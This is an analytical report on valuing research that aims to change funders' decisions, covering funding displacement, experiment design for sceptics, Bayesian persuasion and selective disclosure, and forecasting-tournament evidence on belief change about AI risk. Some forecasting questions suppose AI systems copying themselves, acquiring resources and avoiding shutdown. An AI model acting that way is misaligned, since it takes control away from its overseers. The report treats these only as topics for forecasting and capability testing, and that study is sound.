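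Displacing other funders' money can greatly reduce a grant's benefit. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) considers a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine. GiveWell estimates that if it didn't pay, the probability that one of the two big malaria funders would do so is 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. If GiveWell does pay, that funder's money goes to other things, which are about 14% as valuable. On these figures, a grant achieves 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 83% of its apparent benefit in Sokoto, but only 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.14 = 44% in Togo. This difference is one of the main reasons GiveWell rates the programme as about 30 times as cost-effective as giving cash in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo.

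When a reader asked where the 20% and 65% came from, a staff member replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses", and the ranges are wide as a result. For the same programme in Burkina Faso, the adjustment lowers estimated cost-effectiveness by about 43%, with a middle range of 23% to 64%, according to GiveWell's *Center for Global Development* (2024). That page describes a $197,000 grant to a think tank to ask governments and other funders why they leave such good opportunities unfunded. GiveWell was worried that some of them wouldn't answer honestly, which would make these probabilities harder to estimate.

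Research that redirects money needs the same adjustment. In the worked example, suppose there is a 40% chance that another funder would have paid for the $100-per-DALY programme anyway and now spends its $1M at $200 per DALY instead. In that case the net gain is 4,000 DALYs, because the other funder's new programme averts 5,000 and the persuaded funder's old one no longer averts its 1,000. The average gain falls from 9,000 to 7,000, and the cost of the research rises from $48 to $62 per DALY. If the other funder moves its money because it expects the persuaded one to pay, the loss is a negative coordination value. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, similarly notes that donations brought in by organisations that raise money for charities may displace other funding, and would have had some other use.

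### Applying the model to AI strategy research

The formula also reproduces the earlier figures for Funders A and B if we replace DALYs per dollar with units of value. B's grant puts 90 units at stake. Using A's credence, r is 0.65 and d is 12/13, so the study is worth 0.65 × 11/13 × 90 = 49.5 units. Using B's credence, it is worth 0.4 × 0.125 × 90 = 4.5 units. If B has only a 30% chance of acting on a favourable result, these values fall to 14.85 and 1.35 units.

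In the global health example, the chance that the recommendation is wrong reduces the report's value by 2%. By B's credence, a favourable result is right only 56% of the time, and this reduces the value by 87.5%. The chance of error is therefore one of the most important inputs for AI strategy, though it hardly matters for malaria nets. A's confidence also makes the study look worthwhile at almost any chance of persuading B. If the study cost $115,000 that A would otherwise spend on the intervention, A would give up 0.69 units. By A's credence, the study would be worthwhile even if B had only a 1.4% chance of acting.

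There is also no agreed unit of benefit. Rethink Priorities launched a fund in May 2026 that compares malaria nets with AI policy grants on one scale, measuring grants addressing global catastrophes in expected life-years saved. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* uses dollars. It starts from the roughly $10M at which US policymakers value a life, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Others count quality-adjusted years of research, which measure how much research gets done but not whether anyone acts on it. Converting between life-years and dollars is fairly easy, but estimating how much a policy changes the probability of a catastrophe is hard. By comparison, when Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, re-estimated the cost-effectiveness of a set of GiveWell's grants in 2025, its figures were on average only 11% higher than GiveWell's.

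AI strategy researchers also have few large funders to persuade. The Counterfactual puts the OpenAI Foundation's equity at $180 billion, so a report that moved 1% of it would move as much money as 1,800 reports that each moved a funder's entire $1 million. The average response across many funders is a poor guide to how one such foundation will respond. If it declines, the researchers may have no comparable funder to approach, and if it agrees, other funders will probably change their plans. AI companies may respond too. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that estimates of the value of safety work and safety funding must account for how other people respond, especially where the work is commercially useful to the companies.

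No published estimate seems to apply the model to AI strategy research. The closest attempts come from the same organisation, Rethink Priorities (2023), which built the funder model into a larger tool that also covers existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. However, the part of the tool that values research handles only global health and animal welfare. In the part on existential risk, AI projects have a real chance of backfiring. When the model allowed for a long future, the estimated value of these projects kept switching between positive and negative from one run to the next, even with 150,000 simulations per run. The estimate took billions of simulations to stabilise.

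The model behind the 2026 fund includes AI grants, but not research meant to improve giving decisions. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* says the model also leaves out effects between funders, because there is little data on what each would otherwise have done. It adds that one bad intervention can harm the prospects of other interventions, and that this worry may be greatest in AI, where many groups are trying to influence policy in the same countries.

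A more modest estimate for AI strategy research would give the chance that a named funder changes a particular decision, how much money that would move, how long the change would otherwise have taken, and which other funders would step in or withdraw. It would not convert these into lives saved or risk reduced. People who disagree about whether the intervention helps could still check the estimates against what funders do, then apply their own credence that it helps.

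## Designing research to convince people who start from different beliefs

The best study design for the sponsor's own use can be a poor one for convincing a sceptic. Of the two studies compared earlier, one detects harm half the time and the other detects benefit half the time, and neither gives false positives. For A's own grant, the harm study is worth 1 unit and the benefit study is worth nothing.

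The ranking of the two studies reverses when Funder B is the reader. If the harm study finds no harm, B's credence rises from 0.3 to only 0.46, so B keeps its money whatever the result. If the benefit study succeeds, B becomes certain that the intervention helps and funds it. A gives this outcome a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and a gain of 90 units, so the benefit study is worth 36 units to A, even though it could never change A's own grant.

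### Designing an experiment for someone else's analysis

The standard theory of experimental design considers only one person. In *Bayesian Experimental Design*, Chaloner and Verdinelli's rule is to pick the design that gives the highest expected value when the choice is made after seeing the result. The same prior gives the probability of each result and determines what the reader will do after seeing it.

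Etzioni and Kadane (1993), in *Optimal Experimental Design for Another's Analysis*, studied the case where one party designs an experiment and another analyses it. The two parties have the same goal, but their priors may differ. *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design* (2026) uses the example of a teacher who designs an experiment for a student. The teacher's beliefs determine which results to expect, and the student's beliefs determine what the student will conclude from them.

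For Funders A and B, the expected value of the outcome with the study becomes

Σ_r P_A(r) · E_A[V(a_B(r)) | r]

where a_B(r) is the choice that B thinks best after result r. The probabilities and payoffs use A's credence, but the choice depends on B's. The table below applies this to studies of different accuracy, assuming that B funds when it is exactly indifferent.

| Accuracy of the study | Value for A's own grant | Value of B's response, by A's credence | Value of B's response, by B's credence |
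|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 49.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 1 | 63 | 18 |
| 100% | 2 | 72 | 27 |

A would change its own grant only if the study were right more than 80% of the time, but B will respond to a favourable result at 70%. Most of what A can gain through B comes from reaching 70% accuracy. Before paying for a study, a sponsor who wants to convince B should therefore find out how much evidence B needs. Guessing is risky because if B's credence were 0.2, B would need 80% accuracy, and the 75% study would persuade neither A nor B.

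Etzioni and Kadane also looked at sample size, for normally distributed data with a constant cost per observation. A small example shows what disagreement does in that setting. Suppose the designer and the reader are each uncertain about some quantity, with a standard deviation of 1, and each observation has an error with the same standard deviation. If their best guesses differ by δ, the designer expects the reader's estimate after n observations to have a squared error of

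(n + 1 + δ²) / (n + 1)²

If an observation is worth collecting only when it reduces squared error by at least 0.01, the best sample is 9 observations when the two agree and 12 when their guesses are 2 apart. The designer adds the extra observations to outweigh a starting point they think is wrong. *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors* (2024) finds a similar pattern in tests of whether an effect exists. The required samples are considerably larger with a prior centred on no effect than with one that favours a large effect.

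A study usually has more than one reader, and Burt's *Towards agreement* sets a harder target, which is a sample large enough that a class of people with different priors will probably all reach the correct decision. With one study that is right 75% of the time, A thinks there is a 60% chance that both funders will choose correctly, because A funds even after an unfavourable result. Raising that chance to 90% would take nine such studies with independent errors.

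### Why a sceptical audience justifies randomisation

In a randomised experiment, chance decides which participants get the treatment. A lone Bayesian has no strict reason to randomise, because by her own beliefs some allocation of participants is at least as good as every other, and chance can't improve on it. Chaloner and Verdinelli cite the view of the statisticians Lindley and Novick that randomisation is unnecessary for Bayesian inference and "merely useful". Yet drug companies and development economists spend a lot of effort and money to randomise.

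Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, explain this by the audience. Regulators, journal referees and governments have to accept the result, and they don't share the experimenter's prior. In the model, the experimenter chooses the design that maximises

λ × (expected payoff by her own prior) + (1 − λ) × (expected payoff by the prior under which the design does worst)

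where λ is the weight she gives to her own judgement. If λ is 1, some fixed allocation is always optimal. If λ is lower and the sample is large enough, she should randomise.

Randomisation helps to persuade sceptics because any fixed allocation leaves some combinations of person and treatment unobserved, and a sceptic can believe that those combinations contain the decisive information. For example, if the experimenter gives a programme to the first half of an alphabetical list of schools, someone may believe that those schools differ from the rest. Random assignment leaves no such pattern to object to. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with payoffs measured as the probability of a successful outcome, a standard randomised trial with N participants falls short of the ideal decision by at most 1/√N, whatever the reader's prior. A fixed design falls short by more than (1 − λ)ξ, where 1 −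 λ is the weight the experimenter gives to her audience and ξ measures how much the unobserved combinations could matter to a sceptic. In their example ξ is 1/8, so an experimenter who gives her audience half the weight should randomise once she has more than 256 participants.

People with different priors can accept a random procedure before the draw, but Banerjee and colleagues note that someone may well find a fault in the actual allocation once they see it.

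### What strategy researchers can do instead

Randomisation is valuable to a sceptic because it prevents a researcher who wants a particular result from choosing the evidence. AI strategy researchers can't randomly assign countries to slow frontier AI development, but they have other ways to give up that choice.

A and B, who disagree about whether slowing AI development helps or harms, could register predictions before collecting any evidence. Each would write down what they expect to see if slowing helps and what they expect if it harms, such as whether rivals speed up after one company delays a release. A prediction is useful only if the outcome is more likely in one case than in the other. Banerjee and colleagues note that analysis plans fixed in advance are hard to justify in a Bayesian framework as long as all the data are made available. The case for fixing them is stronger in strategy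 research, where the "data" are often an author's reading of events. If A decides only afterwards what counts as a rival speeding up, B can't easily tell how A would have read the opposite outcome.

A can also let B, the sceptic, choose the test. Given a choice between the harm study and the benefit study, B would choose the benefit study, because by B's own credence it is worth 13.5 units and the harm study is worth nothing. A would also want B to read the benefit study. For field experiments, Banerjee and colleagues suggest drawing several random allocations, up to the smaller of 100 and the number of participants, and letting the people affected choose among them. Similarly, in historical research, A and B could agree on a list of past attempts to restrain a technology, draw several random sets of cases from it, and study the set B chooses. This would give B some control without letting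 either side select only the cases that suit it.

If A writes that it is now 92% confident the intervention helps, B learns little, because that number includes A's prior. B can use a statement about the strength of the evidence, such as that a favourable result is three times as likely if the intervention helps as if it harms. B multiplies its prior odds of 3 to 7 by three to get 9 to 7, a probability of 0.5625. A published model with adjustable inputs does this calculation for readers who enter their own credences, and shows them which inputs their disagreement depends on. How much a given answer would narrow the gap between two people, called its value of discrimination, is a separate question.

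All three methods require A and B to agree roughly on how reliable the evidence is. If B thinks the study is right only 65% of the time, a favourable result won't persuade B to fund, however carefully A registered the study. Disagreement about reliability is likely to be the main obstacle in AI strategy, because so much of the evidence comes from other technologies and periods. Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg, in *Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity*, conclude that applying results in a new setting remains subjective even when researchers can collect large samples. Better design can settle what happened in past arms races, but B may still doubt that AI will be similar. A should therefore ask B how reliable the method is before paying for the study.

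### Advisers who disagree work harder and disclose less

So far the researchers have reported whatever they found. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) examines what happens when researchers can withhold their findings. In the model, a decision-maker consults an adviser who wants the same outcomes but has a different prior. The adviser chooses how hard to look for evidence, and more effort makes finding some more likely. He can withhold what he finds but can't falsify it.

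An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker has two extra reasons to do research. The first is that he expects the evidence to move the decision-maker toward his view. In the running example, B expects its own credence to average 0.3 after the 75% study, the same as before. A thinks a favourable result is more likely, and so expects B's credence to average 0.41. An adviser who shared B's prior would expect no change on average, even if he preferred that B spend the money.

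The second reason is that B may become more sceptical if A publishes nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that A's search produces a study that is right 75% of the time, and that A publishes only favourable results. If B knows this and sees no study, its credence should fall from 0.3 to 0.23, because A may have withheld an unfavourable result. Che and Kartik call this "prejudice", though it is rational, and an adviser can avoid it only by finding evidence he is willing to show.

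An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker also hides evidence against his own view. Che and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker with a wide choice of advisers should pick one who disagrees at least slightly. When the disagreement is very small, he withholds almost nothing, but his motive to persuade is already large by comparison. If the decision-maker delegates the decision to him, both extra motives disappear. This suggests that B should consult someone slightly more hopeful about the intervention than B is. A, at 0.8, is much more hopeful than that, so B has good reason to expect A to work hard but also to withhold evidence.

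An adviser can also avoid unwelcome evidence by never looking for it. Benkert, Matysková and Starkov (2025), in *Strategic Attribute Learning*, study a researcher who divides a fixed number of tests among several aspects of a question. Every result is public, so she can't hide anything. However, she and the decision-maker may disagree about how much each aspect should affect the decision. If her weight on an aspect is α_R and the decision-maker's is α_D, her incentive to study it depends on

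2α_R α_D − α_D²

If this is zero or negative, she doesn't study the aspect. That happens when the decision-maker gives it no weight, or at least twice the weight she does. For example, suppose she thinks a finding should move a policy by 1 step and the decision-maker would move it by 2. The policy would then be 1 step too far instead of 1 step short, so she gains nothing from the finding. If the decision-maker would move it by 3 steps, the policy would end up 2 steps too far, and she would rather not produce the finding.

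An AI policy researcher could be in the same position if she thought that evidence about a particular misuse risk justified modest rules but expected a government to respond with sweeping ones. Pre-registration would not reveal the problem, because every study she ran would be honest. Benkert and colleagues also find that a manager whose analysts all think she overreacts can do better with an analyst who is strongly biased towards a single aspect, since that analyst will at least study something. For the same reason, a foundation has some grounds to fund researchers with different preoccupations.

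### How much can a sponsor shade its results?

Now suppose A writes the report on the 75% study and B can't see the data. After an unfavourable result, A's credence is still 4/7, so A still thinks B's money would do good. If B also funded after unfavourable results, A would gain a further 0.35 × 9 × 1.43 = 4.5 units. This gives A a reason to report every result as favourable.

If A does that, B learns nothing from a favourable report. If B understands this, its credence stays at 0.3, it keeps its $9M, and A loses all 49.5 units.

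Kamenica and Gentzkow's (2011) theory of Bayesian persuasion covers the options between an honest report and one that is always favourable. The sender chooses in advance what a test will reveal, and the receiver knows the choice. The sender can't lie about the outcome but can design a test that makes some bad cases look good. In *Strategic Research Funding*, Escudé and Sinander (2019) summarise the main result, which is that the sender can bring about any distribution of the receiver's beliefs whose average is the receiver's prior. B's credence must still average 0.3, but A has some control over how often it reaches 0.5, the level at which B will fund.

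Let s be the share of unfavourable results that A misreports as favourable. B assigns probability 0.225 + 0.075s to the intervention helping and A reporting a favourable result, and 0.175 + 0.525s to the intervention harming and A reporting a favourable result. After a favourable report, B funds the intervention if the first probability is at least as large as the second, which is true when s is at most 1/9.

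| Unfavourable results that A passes off | B's credence after a favourable report | Value to A | Benefit to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5625 | 49.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 9 | 0.5 | 50 | 0 |
| All | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

At the limit, A gains 0.5 units and B loses its entire 4.5-unit benefit from the study. A gets this gain only if it commits to exactly this rate of shading and B believes that it has. A strategy study usually happens once, and B can't tell from one report whether A shades one unfavourable result in nine or one in three. If B suspects even slightly more than one in nine, A loses everything. A would be risking 49.5 units to gain half a unit, so it does much better to give up control of the report, for instance by having someone else write it or by publishing the data.

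Whether A has a reason to shade the result depends on the study's accuracy. If a study that is right 90% of the time gave an unfavourable result, A's own credence would fall to 0.31 and A would no longer want B to fund, so A would report the result honestly out of self-interest. This holds only when the study is more than 80% accurate, which is also when it has own-decision value for A. Researchers are therefore tempted to shade a result when it would not change their own minds. Before the study starts, a sceptical reader can ask the sponsor which result would make it withdraw its own grant. If no result would, the reader should want someone else to control the reporting.

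This argument depends on A caring about what the intervention does. A research group whose own donors reward it for the amount of money it moves would gain by reporting some harmful cases as beneficial, even with a perfect test. It can do so in up to 3/7 of harmful cases before B stops responding, since 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3, which equals B's credence that the intervention helps. B then expects to fund 60% of the time, although it thinks there is only a 30% chance that the intervention helps, and it expects no benefit from the test. A would lose 7.7 units by doing this, because it thinks that each of those extra grants does harm. Money moved is therefore a dangerous target as well as a poor measure of a study's value, because it gives researchers a reason to misrepresent even the results that convince them.

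A sponsor can get a similar effect without misreporting anything. Suppose A privately runs the 75% study twice and publishes the better result. If B believes the study was run only once, A gains 10.1 units compared with an honest single study, while B goes from an expected gain of 4.5 units to an expected loss of 2.25. Once B thinks it more than two-thirds likely that A works this way, B ignores favourable reports. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can run others in private and disclose only some of them. The sender can't get as much as it would under full commitment if it could gain from selecting among experiments and the receiver is uncertain enough about how many it can run.

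Pre-registration is weak in AI strategy because researchers can easily run several analyses and register only one. A second clinical trial is hard to hide because it needs patients and money, but trying a second set of model assumptions, or another reading of the same history, may take only an afternoon. Registering one analysis therefore proves little unless the researcher can also show that they didn't run others.

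### When a sponsor should reveal everything

Even an honest sponsor can prefer less evidence. Suppose A could run a second 75% study for free and would publish both results. B would now fund only if both were favourable, because one favourable and one unfavourable result would leave B's credence at 0.3. By A's credence, the second study lowers the value of B's response from 49.5 to 39.4 units, so A would rather not run it, even though by B's credence it raises that value from 4.5 to 11.25. But a third study would raise A's figure to 57.9 units, and conclusive evidence would raise it to 72.

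Escudé and Sinander study this trade-off over time, using research on climate change as an example. A planner decides at each moment whether to keep funding research. Everyone sees the findings, and the public decides whether to act. The public acts only if its credence that the threat is real is at least 2/3, whereas the planner would act at 1/3 or above. If the credence reaches exactly 2/3, the planner can stop the research and keep the public acting permanently. If she continues, early findings may lower the credence, and the public may stop acting for a while. An impatient planner stops the research at this point, while a patient one continues until the answer is clear.

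They then let the two sides have different priors but the same preferences. If those preferences make information valuable, a sufficiently patient sponsor provides full information, however far apart the priors are. This is because A and B converge if they interpret the same evidence in the same way. A's odds are always about 9.3 times B's, but with enough evidence both credences approach 0 or both approach 1, and in either case the funders agree about what to do. Evidence that moves B away from A's view is a setback for A only until more evidence arrives.

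This result is encouraging for honest sponsors, but AI strategy fits its conditions badly. The model's outcome depends on the sponsor's impatience multiplied by the noise in the research. Strategy research is noisy, and a funder who expects the important decisions within a few years can't wait for the evidence to converge. Escudé and Sinander also leave out the cost of research. Their result requires that the parties disagree only about beliefs. An AI company that would lose revenue from a slowdown also has different goals from A, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the company to fund research until the truth comes out.

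### Research that openly takes a side

Some organisations openly commission research to support a conclusion they already hold. Che and Kartik's result offers a reasonable defence of this practice, since people who disagree with the prevailing view work harder to find evidence. Readers who know an author's position can allow for it, and may end up well informed if both sides openly commission such research. Benkert and colleagues extend Che and Kartik's model and find that competition polarises media outlets but benefits the voter who relies on them.

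Readers can allow for an omission only if they know roughly what could have been left out. In Che and Kartik's model, the adviser has at most one piece of evidence, which the decision-maker can verify. Someone writing an AI strategy report chooses among many cases, arguments and modelling assumptions, and readers never see the ones not chosen. The voter also needs a competing outlet to correct for omissions, so this correction is unavailable when only one side has studied a question.

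Critics of advocacy research can add that it damages other people's work. Suppose some authors would report a favourable result whatever they found, and B can't tell them from honest authors. The arithmetic is the same as for shading. If more than one report in nine comes from such an author, B ignores every favourable report, including those from honest 75% studies.

Advocates' best answer is that this objection applies only to disguised advocacy. If an organisation states its position, B can judge its reports separately, without losing trust in everyone else's. Advocates can also argue that a neutral study may never happen, because nobody without a strong view wants to pay for it. Both points are fair, and they are good reasons to label advocacy instead of discouraging it.

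A may try to convince B of an intervention's value with a report that would have reached the same conclusion whatever the truth. The conclusion is then no evidence for B, and only the facts that B can check should change B's credence. Those facts may be enough if B had overlooked something. If B already knows them and still doubts the intervention, A needs to fund a study that could have come out the other way.

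## How far research has moved other people's beliefs and policies

The example assumes that Funder B updates by Bayes' rule and then acts, so B funds the intervention after a favourable report. Real readers of AI research may do neither. Much of the evidence on how they update comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has twice brought together people who disagree about AI risk and encouraged them to persuade one another.

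The first attempt was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Specialists argued with "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records of short-range prediction. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, few minds changed even among the most active participants, although persuading others earned them money.

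### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Critics of the tournament blamed its format. Discussion had declined over the months, and one participant had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more contact between them, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

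The institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% and had explained their reasons well. It also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew AI well. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, summarised that person's view, and looked for evidence that would change either person's mind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

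Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Much of this small convergence had little to do with the project. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to react. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, by a total of 55 percentage points, and none raised theirs. Three of the six, who accounted for 38 of those points, credited the public and political reaction. The one who moved furthest, from 60% to 30%, called it only part of the reason. Of the other three, one cited the project's discussions, one cited evidence on how often *Homo sapiens* had driven other human species extinct, and one gave no reason. The institute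 had no comparison group, so it is impossible to know how far the medians would have moved without the project.

In a survey at the end, each group summarised the other's case in terms close to the other's own, so ignorance of the opposing arguments doesn't explain the result well. But a reader of the summary posted by the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that the sceptics' version left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

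Another reader wrote that if a long argument fails to move a group of people chosen for their good predictions, that is a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. He is partly right. When a sceptic has read A's whole case and still disagrees, A should probably lower its credence a little. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within two years, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to questions about the year 2100. Their disagreement is therefore weaker evidence against the argument than their records suggest.

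The study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Scientists who have used this method on their own disputes report somewhat more movement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% described some updating of beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up their original theory. These figures rely on people's accounts of their own and their opponents' open-mindedness, so the 34% may be too high.

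### How much would an answer change one person's belief?

The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by what they call "value of information", the expected change in a belief. Unlike the value of information used so far in this report, their measure ignores what anyone does with that belief.

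Let p be a person's credence in a catastrophe and c the probability that some earlier event happens. The person's credence will be p₁ if the event happens and p₀ if it doesn't. The score is

c · K(p₁, p) + (1 − c) · K(p₀, p)

where

K(x, y) = x · log₁₀(x/y) + (1 − x) · log₁₀((1 − x)/(1 − y))

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities. It is the expected improvement in a forecaster's accuracy, on a logarithmic scale, from using x instead of y when x is right. Because of the logarithm, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than it would in percentage points.

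In the report's example, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she raises her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she lowers it to 15.7%. The question's score is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur would score 0.217, so the question scores about 2% of the maximum, though it would still have ranked among the concerned group's best.

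A sponsor can't use this score as a price, because the score doesn't depend on whether a change of belief crosses a decision threshold. In the running example, the 75% study scores 0.037 for Funder A, which is eight times the score of Alice's question and 17% of the maximum. Yet the study is worth nothing to A, who funds the intervention whatever the result. For Funder B, the same study scores only slightly higher, at 0.048, but is worth 4.5 units.

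It is still useful for finding out what people think is relevant. Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether US economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. Each group's best question resolving by 2030 was whether the people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics trusted superforecasters, and the concerned group trusted five well-known researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A strategy report may therefore influence B more by convincing two or three people B respects than by reaching B directly.

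The institute now asks a standing panel of experts to predict their peers' opinions. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average panellist expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, but changed the wording after readers objected that it had not asked the panel for a probability.

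### How much would an answer narrow a disagreement?

The second measure, value of discrimination, compares two people. It is how much the answer to a question is expected to change the gap between their credences. Let a and b be the two credences, with the subscripts 1 and 0 for their values after the event happens or fails to happen. Their disagreement is D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a), and

value of discrimination = D(a, b) − [m · D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − m) · D(a₀, b₀)]

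Here m is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the event. Rosenberg and colleagues convert each probability to odds, multiply the two odds, take the square root, and convert the result back to a probability. The two people should disagree less once they know the answer if the measure is positive, and more if it is negative.

The best question for narrowing the gap between sceptics and concerned participants was whether METR or a similar group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would find, by the end of 2030, that the leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The table shows the median pair, using the report's aliases for the participants.

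| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that testers find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The compromise probability is 22.2%. Disagreement on the logarithmic scale is now 0.493 and is expected to fall to 0.466, so the question would remove about 5% of it. In percentage points, the expected gap falls from 22.7 to about 21.7. (The report prints 21.48, apparently because it applies the logarithmic percentage directly to the gap in points.)

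Even this modest figure depends on using the compromise credence, just as persuasion value depends on whose credence is used. With Yael's own 31.5%, her average final estimate is 22.9%, where she started, and the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap shrinks by 1.8 points, because he expects a finding that will reassure her. So the convergence comes almost entirely from the possibility that Yael is wrong about what the testers will find.

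The answers to some questions would widen disagreement. The most divisive question was whether at least three of the five alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. One concerned participant put the risk at 30%, and would lower that to 15% if the researchers did and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. The sceptic in the same pair put it at 0.0000001% and wouldn't change that estimate either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, so the expected result is a wider gap between the two participants.

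On the same measure, the 75% study would remove about 20% of the disagreement between Funders A and B, roughly four times as much as the best question did for Blake and Yael. A sponsor who plans on a study like that is assuming much better evidence than 22 people came up with in eight weeks. Even after a favourable result, A and B would still be 36 points apart, but B would fund anyway because B only has to pass 0.5, whether or not the two agree.

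People with very different forecasts may support the same AI policy. One sceptic in the project thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. The two groups were also much closer on longer-term risks. The median forecast for severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Research on how soon to act would address this dispute better than another general argument that AI could be dangerous.

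### Demonstrations and theory

A theoretical solution to the alignment problem, accepted by most people who had thought about it carefully, would have cut the concerned group's median risk estimate from 25% to 2% but left the sceptics' at 0.1%. If METR had found the dangerous abilities, the sceptics' median would have risen from 0.1% to 1%, and two increasingly deadly disasters caused by AI would have had a similar effect. Sceptics doubted long chains of reasoning about the future in general, and wanted to see AI systems show the predicted behaviour.

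This favours tests, incidents and case histories over conceptual argument, at least for strategy researchers writing for sceptics. Persuasion is still not easy. The median sceptic gave only a 1% chance that the testers would find those abilities by the end of 2030, and so didn't expect the question to change their views much. These figures are also people's 2023 predictions of how they would update, some of them made in about ten minutes. Someone who expected to become ten times as worried might find the actual event less alarming than it had sounded. One sceptic had already listed reasons why a positive finding need not lead to disaster, including the possibility that the systems would have the abilities "only barely".

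Choosing questions more carefully can help research change beliefs. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how much the answer to each question would change the probability they gave to AI causing extinction by 2100. They did the same for the AI questions with the most forecasters on two public platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025).

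The most informative question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, gave 6.3% of the maximum information, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the platforms. As in the 2023 project, superforecasters favoured questions about concrete harm, while experts cared more about alignment and advanced abilities. The factor of nine is uncertain because there were only eight judges, and the method takes a lot of work. But the comparison suggests that a popular question can be a poor choice for a study meant to persuade. Interviewing a few sceptics before choosing a topic would take very little work compared with the study.

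### People who are new to the subject

The institute studied people who already had firm views, and newcomers change their minds more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a book event at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly using objections he had collected beforehand, before the audience asked questions.

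Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the risk, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Prior knowledge made a clear difference:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
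| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The average shift of 12 points in about an hour is far larger than the sceptics' shift in 80 hours. But the comparison is biased in the event's favour, because the audience had chosen to come, the survey followed immediately, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. Nobody measured whether the change lasted a week, and the speaker was one of the two people who analysed the results. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers at all, but with so small a group, their apparent resistance may be due to chance.

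The event also had little room to change what people wanted done. Before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. The risk estimates moved a lot among people who already supported action. Funder A would be in the same position if it spent its money persuading another funder to move from 0.7 to 0.9.

Research is more likely to change the beliefs of officials who don't yet have a settled view than those of a well-read opponent. The researcher also has more responsibility when writing for such officials, because newcomers can't easily tell a good argument from a one-sided one.

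### Experiments with policymakers

An official convinced by research may still do nothing. Economists have tested this with real governments, though on much easier subjects than AI.

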